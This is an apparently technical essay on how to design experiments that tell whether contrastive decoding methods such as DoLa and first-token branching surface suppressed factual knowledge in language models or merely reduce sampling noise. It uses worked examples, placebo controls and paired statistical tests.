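The facts a model recalls while reasoning can also be false. A search-enabled model checked these facts, and reasoning that contained a false statement was substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer. The false statement may have caused the wrong answer, or both may have occurred because the model knew little about the subject.

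## Which experiments would separate the two explanations?

Most of the experiments below compare answers to the same questions under several decoding rules, because average scores cannot separate the two explanations. A rule that surfaces suppressed knowledge should correct some of greedy decoding's errors, and should do so more often than an equally large but uninformative change.

### Sampling and greedy decoding in one grid

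The simplest experiment compares three conditions under both random sampling and greedy decoding: the method turned off, its plausibility cutoff alone, and the full method. The prompt, length limit and repetition penalty stay the same throughout.

| | Cutoff only, compared with off | Full method, compared with cutoff only |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Higher if less noise helps | Equal if noise explains the gain |
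| Greedy | Equal by construction | Higher if the method surfaces more answers than it loses |

The cutoff keeps the top token, so it should not change greedy output, and any difference points to a bug or unstable hardware. The studies of image models ran most of this grid of experiments, but it has still not been run for recall from memory.

To control for the contrast's sharpening effect, the experimenter should also run ordinary sampling at a lower temperature, chosen so that repeated draws agree as often as they do under the full method. If this run scores as well as the full method, reduced noise is enough to explain the gain over sampling.

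A gain under greedy decoding can't come from less sampling noise, but it could come from fewer refusals or better formatting. The lack of a gain is also ambiguous, as a larger example shows.

### One hundred questions

Suppose a test has 100 questions. On 40 of them, the correct answer is the model's most likely answer, with probability 0.7. On 20, the correct answer has probability 0.2 and a wrong answer is more likely. On the remaining 40, the model never produces the correct answer. Sampling gets 40 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.2 = 32 right on average, and greedy decoding gets 40. The last two columns show two hypothetical methods that also score 40.

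| Correct answer | Questions | Sampling | Greedy | Method M | Method N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | 40 | 28 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Outranked | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Absent | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 32 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Both methods beat sampling by eight points and tie with greedy decoding. Method M matches greedy decoding on every question, so it has only removed noise. Method N correctly answers ten questions that greedy decoding gets wrong, but misses ten that greedy decoding gets right. If N had missed 14 of these, it would have scored 36, below greedy decoding, but it would still have surfaced ten answers.

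Before applying the decoding method, the experimenter sorts the questions by whether the unmodified model ranks the correct answer first, a close second or far down. The experimenter then applies the method and counts the answers that change in each group. If the gains come from less sampling noise, the method should correct none of greedy decoding's errors, whereas surfacing suppressed knowledge should correct some of the errors where the right answer was outranked.

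In practice, equal totals can hide differences in which questions are answered correctly. *Lost in Contrast* (2026) compares two implementations of the same contrastive method on 101 questions about images. With one model, both got 29 right, but each answered four questions correctly that the other got wrong. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) tracks these differences in models that process sound by measuring the share of greedy decoding's errors that contrastive decoding corrects and the share of greedy decoding's correct answers that it keeps.

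Almost any change would flip some answers. In multiple-choice tests that reorder the options, *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) finds that answers flip mostly where the two leading options are close in probability. A method that corrects ten questions where the right answer was a close second may only have disturbed near-ties, so its corrections need to be compared with a placebo, described below.

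Longer answers are harder to sort because the correct answer may have several spellings, and its first token may also begin a wrong answer. The experimenter should add up the probabilities of all accepted forms of each answer rather than rely on the rank of one token.

### Flips among confident errors

Huang, Li and colleagues ran a partial version of this test in *The Alignment Paradox*, a preprint from September 2026. They took 200 questions that a model answered wrongly and 200 that it answered correctly, all with high confidence (an average token probability of at least 0.95). They then subtracted an earlier layer's scores, trying 24 settings across two models. The table shows four of these settings. The rank is that of the correct answer's first token, apparently the median over the errors.

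| Model | Layer subtracted | Errors corrected | Correct answers lost | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 22 | 16 | 16 → 20 |
| Mistral-7B | 31 of 32 | 3 | 6 | 16 → 21.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35 of 36 | 4 | 0 | 7 → 7.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 of 36 | 8 | 89 | 7 → 11 |

The first row resembles method N. The contrast corrected 22 answers that greedy decoding got wrong, but the correct token's typical rank fell, so the contrast did not generally move the model towards the truth.

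The equal group sizes also make the result look better than it would on the full set of questions, where the instruction-tuned Mistral model gave 4,133 confident correct answers and 1,366 confident wrong ones. At the rates in the first row, the contrast would correct about 150 errors and lose about 330 correct answers.

Confident errors are a hard test for surfacing. On questions about obscure subjects, the correct first token had a median rank of 42 in Mistral and 16 in Qwen. On the better-known facts in TriviaQA, the medians were 6 and 5, but even the second-ranked token has a probability of at most 0.05 when the top token has 0.95, and DoLa's usual cutoff would remove it. The contrast here evidently ran without that cutoff, which would have protected nearly all the answers that were already correct. The results therefore give little evidence about questions on which the correct answer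 is a close second, where surfacing has its best chance.

### Repeated sampling

Many draws from the unmodified model can show whether a correct answer was within reach. The usual measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If n draws include c correct ones, the estimate for one question, as Ye and colleagues give it, is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

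The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n, without replacement, are all wrong.

In the 100-question example, sampling scores 32 with one draw, 43.6 with two, 57.9 with ten and almost 60 with a hundred. Greedy decoding stays at 40 however often it runs. A method that only removes noise should therefore raise the one-draw score and lower the many-draw score, while a method that brings out absent answers can raise the many-draw score above 60.

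Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues used this measure in their study of reasoning. They note that studies of training for mathematics and code usually find gains at small k but not at large k. Gains only at small k indicate a sharper distribution over answers the model could already give.

A curve of pass@k can't settle the matter alone. Moving an answer from second place to first also raises the score at small k without adding anything at large k, so it looks like noise removal. The experimenter has to split the questions by what the baseline draws contain:

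- the correct answer is the most frequent one;
- it appears, but a wrong answer is more frequent;
- it never appears.

If the method improves on sampling only in the first group, that fits the noise explanation. If it surfaces suppressed knowledge, it should make the correct answer the most frequent one for part of the second group, and perhaps produce correct answers in the third.

This split requires counting how often each wrong answer appears, because the share of correct draws doesn't show whether the correct answer is the most common one. *When to Trust Context* (2025) sorts questions by how many of 32 completions at T = 0.5 are correct, and places those from 30% up to 85% in one group, "Maybe Known". An answer that appears in 40% of draws is the most common if the other draws are scattered over many names, but not if they all give the same wrong name.

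Sorting the questions and testing the decoding method also require separate draws. If a correct answer has a 20% chance of appearing on each draw, it will be missing from all eight draws about 17% of the time. If those eight draws also served as the baseline, a second set of eight from the same unmodified model would often contain the answer and seem to have surfaced suppressed knowledge.

Huang and colleagues drew ten answers for each of 1,000 confident errors. The correct answer made up 7.1% of Mistral's draws and 5.9% of Qwen's at T = 0.7, and 12.4% and 10.8% at T = 1. The higher temperature nearly doubled the share of correct draws, although they write that it spreads the output without restoring accuracy. Ordinary sampling could therefore recover a small part of what greedy decoding got wrong. The test doesn't show whether a contrastive rule would recover more, because they changed only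 the temperature and top-p.

### Branching on the first token

Extra variety can reveal knowledge, because a different opening may lead to text in which the correct answer becomes the most probable. Wang and Zhou (2024) tested this without random sampling in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*. They took the ten most probable first tokens of an answer, completed each greedily, and chose among the results.

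One question was whether the actor Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year. With greedy decoding, PaLM-2 Large, a Google model from 2023, answered that he "was born in an odd year". One of the alternative openings led to "Cage was born in 1964, an even year". The model had stored the year, but its greedy answer gave "odd" without stating the year first.

To choose a path, Wang and Zhou measured how far the top token was ahead of the runner-up, averaged over the tokens of the final answer:

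$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}\right)$$

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, and the two terms are the highest and second-highest probabilities at each token. The table shows PaLM-2 Large's accuracy.

| Choice of path | First 100 GSM8K questions | Even or odd year |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 44% | 57% |
| Most probable of ten | 37% | 55% |
| Most probable per token | 51% | 57% |
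| Largest Δ | 72% | 95% |

With ten paths and only two possible answers, at least one path will usually be right by luck. The 95% is informative because the selection rule picks a path without using the correct answers.

Branching raised accuracy more than ordinary sampling did. On GSM8K, the base model Mistral-7B scored 7.5% with sampling at T = 0.7, 9.9% with greedy decoding, 12.9% with a majority vote over ten samples and 25.1% with branching. Wang and Zhou explain that the model assigns high probability to answering immediately, so random samples seldom begin differently.

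The gains shrank as tasks grew harder. On a task that tracks whether a coin ends heads up, branching raised accuracy from 70% to 94% with two possible flips but only from 48% to 55% with four. On a test of sports knowledge, branching made almost no difference (58.0%, compared with 58.8% for greedy decoding).

Most of these tasks benefit from step-by-step reasoning, whereas recalling who wrote a novel involves no intermediate steps. Running the same procedure on closed-book questions, with results sorted by the first token's rank, would show whether a different first token also helps plain recall. The experiment might need more varied first tokens than the top ten. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026), a later extension to general question answering, reports that the top-ranked branches often collapse into groups of similar wrong paths, so it picks first tokens at widening intervals down the ranking.

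### Placebos of equal size

A placebo changes the model's scores by as much as the real method does but removes the information. *DoubtLess* (Luo and Chen, 2026) includes a good example, although it aimed to shorten reasoning, not improve factuality. A small model reads a large model's reasoning under two instructions, one to be brief and one to be thorough. The method scales the difference between the small model's two sets of scores and uses it to adjust the large model's scores. This shortened Qwen3-32B's reasoning by 31%. Assigning the same adjustments to random candidate tokens changed the length by 1%.

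They also reversed the sign of the contrast, which lengthened the reasoning by 26% on one mathematics competition. Factuality methods should be tested the same way. If subtracting an early layer makes correct answers more likely, adding it should make them less likely.

For DoLa, the placebo would shuffle the log-ratios among the tokens that pass the cutoff. If DoLa surfaces suppressed knowledge, the real contrast should correct more outranked answers than the shuffled one when both lose the same number of leading answers. In the 100-question example, a placebo that replaced the top answer on a random quarter of the questions would lose ten leading answers, as method N does. But it would change the answer on only five of the outranked questions, so it could correct at most five, compared with N's ten.

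Shuffling also removes any general preference in the early layer, such as a preference for common words. A second placebo could use early-layer scores from a different question. These scores would keep that preference but contain no information about the answer.

A factuality method has to beat both its placebo and the unmodified model, because a placebo can make a model worse. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, dividing out a model's own preference for certain option letters made its choices less skewed, while the placebo, the same correction with the letters permuted, made them more skewed.

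One placebo run is also too few, because the result can depend on which random controls are used. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) compares a targeted edit of a model's internal activations with random edits. The 95% interval for the effect included zero with one set of eight random edits but not with another set of eight. Pooling all sixteen gave an inconclusive result.

### Facts the model cannot have learned

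No decoding rule can surface a fact that was never in the training text. Any gain on questions about such facts must therefore come from other effects of the rule, such as better guesses or fewer refusals.

The questions can cover events after the model's release, but some of those events are predictable. Questions about invented people allow tighter control. The experimenter can ask where a fictional person was born, record the model's five most probable answers, and pick one at random as "correct". Any rule that always gives one of the five, no matter which, will then be right 20% of the time. Ordinary sampling will score lower because some draws fall outside the five, so removing noise can still produce a gain on these questions. A contrastive rule should show no gain over greedy decoding.

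The informative experiment would compare real and invented facts whose correct answers start at the same rank and probability. Suppose a contrastive decoding method promotes the correct answer from second place on 30% of the real questions and 10% of the invented ones. That difference would be evidence that the method responds to something the model learned. If both rates were 30%, the method would merely favour second-ranked answers.

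Invented names could also bias the results, because an unfamiliar name may make the model more likely to refuse. The strongest version of the experiment would be to train two copies of a model on different random halves of a set of invented facts, then ask both copies every question. The questions would be identical in wording and difficulty, and the copies would differ only in which facts they had been trained on. However, a model may not store facts from a short round of extra training the same way it stores those from its original training.

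### Equal diversity, length and refusal rate

One decoding method can be more accurate than another because its outputs are shorter, less varied or more often refusals. To control for these differences, experiments can run each method at several settings and compare accuracy where length, diversity and refusal rate are equal. If the gain disappears at equal diversity, a general reduction in randomness explains it. If a method still beats greedy decoding at equal length and refusal rate, the gain may come from surfacing suppressed knowledge.

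Two TruthfulQA examples from Chuang and colleagues show why refusals need this treatment. For the date the Declaration of Independence was signed, greedy decoding gave 4 July 1776 and DoLa gave the correct date, 2 August, which might be surfaced knowledge. On another question, greedy decoding answered "I have no comment" and DoLa gave a detailed wrong answer, which lowers DoLa's score but doesn't show that it lost any knowledge.

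Dropping refusals from each method's score creates another problem, because the methods are then scored on different questions. Suppose greedy decoding answers 60 questions and gets 30 right. A new method gives the same 60 answers, also answers 30 questions that greedy decoding refused, and gets 9 of those right. Its accuracy when answering falls from 50% to 43%, although no answer got worse. Researchers should either score only the questions that both methods answer or instruct the model never to refuse under either method.

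Huang and colleagues required each method to keep at least 97% of the correct answers. This rules out cautious methods that reduce errors but lose too many correct answers. For example, prompting the model to express uncertainty removed 5.6% of its confident errors but kept only 65.2% of its correct answers.

### How many questions and runs

Because every rule answers the same questions, the analysis should be paired. McNemar's test uses only the questions on which two rules disagree. If the new rule corrects b answers and loses c, the test statistic is approximately

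$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

and a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. On 1,000 questions, a gain of three points gives z = 4.7 if the rule corrects 35 answers and loses 5, but only 2.0 if it corrects 130 and loses 100. Small gains need large tests. If 5% of answers change and the true gain is one point, the experimenter needs about 3,900 questions for an 80% chance of detecting it.

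The test compares totals, so it misses method N, for which b and c are both 10 and z is zero. In that case, the evidence for surfacing is how many more corrections method N makes than the placebo.

Sampling needs several runs with different random seeds, but ten runs on the same 1,000 questions do not amount to 10,000 separate questions. Luo and Chen used three seeds per problem and accounted for the repetition by resampling problems to calculate their intervals. Individual answers can change even when the total score is stable. *AutoOnboarder* (2026), a study of AI agents that fill in forms, reports that the variance of the score understates how many cases change outcome between runs.

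Greedy decoding needs to be repeated too, because identical servers can produce different output at T = 0. Two greedy runs without the new decoding rule give a baseline for how many answers change between runs. If those runs differ on 15 questions, and the new rule differs from greedy decoding on 20, most of the 20 differences may have nothing to do with the rule.

Greedy decoding has no settings to adjust, while a contrastive method requires choosing a layer, a strength and a cutoff. The best of 24 settings will look good partly by chance, so the experimenter should choose the setting on one set of questions and report the result on another.

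### Long texts

A biography has no single correct answer to rank, and two decoding rules may produce text about different parts of a person's life. The percentage of true claims can also rise even when the text gives less correct information. A text with 7 true claims out of 10 scores 70%, while one with 4 out of 5 scores 80% with three fewer true claims.

One solution is to turn each fact that either text mentions into a short question, ask the unmodified model those questions, and sort the facts by the rank of the correct answer. This restores the groups from the 100-question example. However, the correct answer may rank differently after a direct question than in the middle of a paragraph.

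Another experiment starts at the first token on which two greedy rules disagree, since their text is identical up to that point. The experimenter records both tokens and lets the ordinary rule finish the text from each, so all later differences follow from that one choice. If the choice is between two birthplaces, the experimenter can look up the correct one's rank and include the change in the flip count. If it is between "He" and "After", the new rule has changed the topic, and a more accurate ending is not evidence that it promoted an outranked fact. This experiment complements the earlier proposal to randomise one part of a sentence, because it uses changes the method actually makes.

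### What remains undone

None of the factuality decoding studies discussed so far sorts a full set of closed-book questions by the correct answer's rank and then counts how many answers flip. Huang and colleagues come closest, but they cover only answers the model gave with high confidence.

Repeated-sampling experiments are further along for reasoning than for decoding. No one has yet made the comparison that Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues made for reasoning with a contrastive rule instead, splitting the questions by whether the correct answer was the most common sampled answer, a less common one, or never appeared.

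None of these studies tests a decoding rule on closed-book questions about facts the model could not have learned. Other studies have used such facts to check probes, and Calderon and colleagues separated encoded from unencoded facts to study reasoning, so most of the materials already exist. With an open-weight model, the three experiments would require no new training, except for the version that compares two trained copies.
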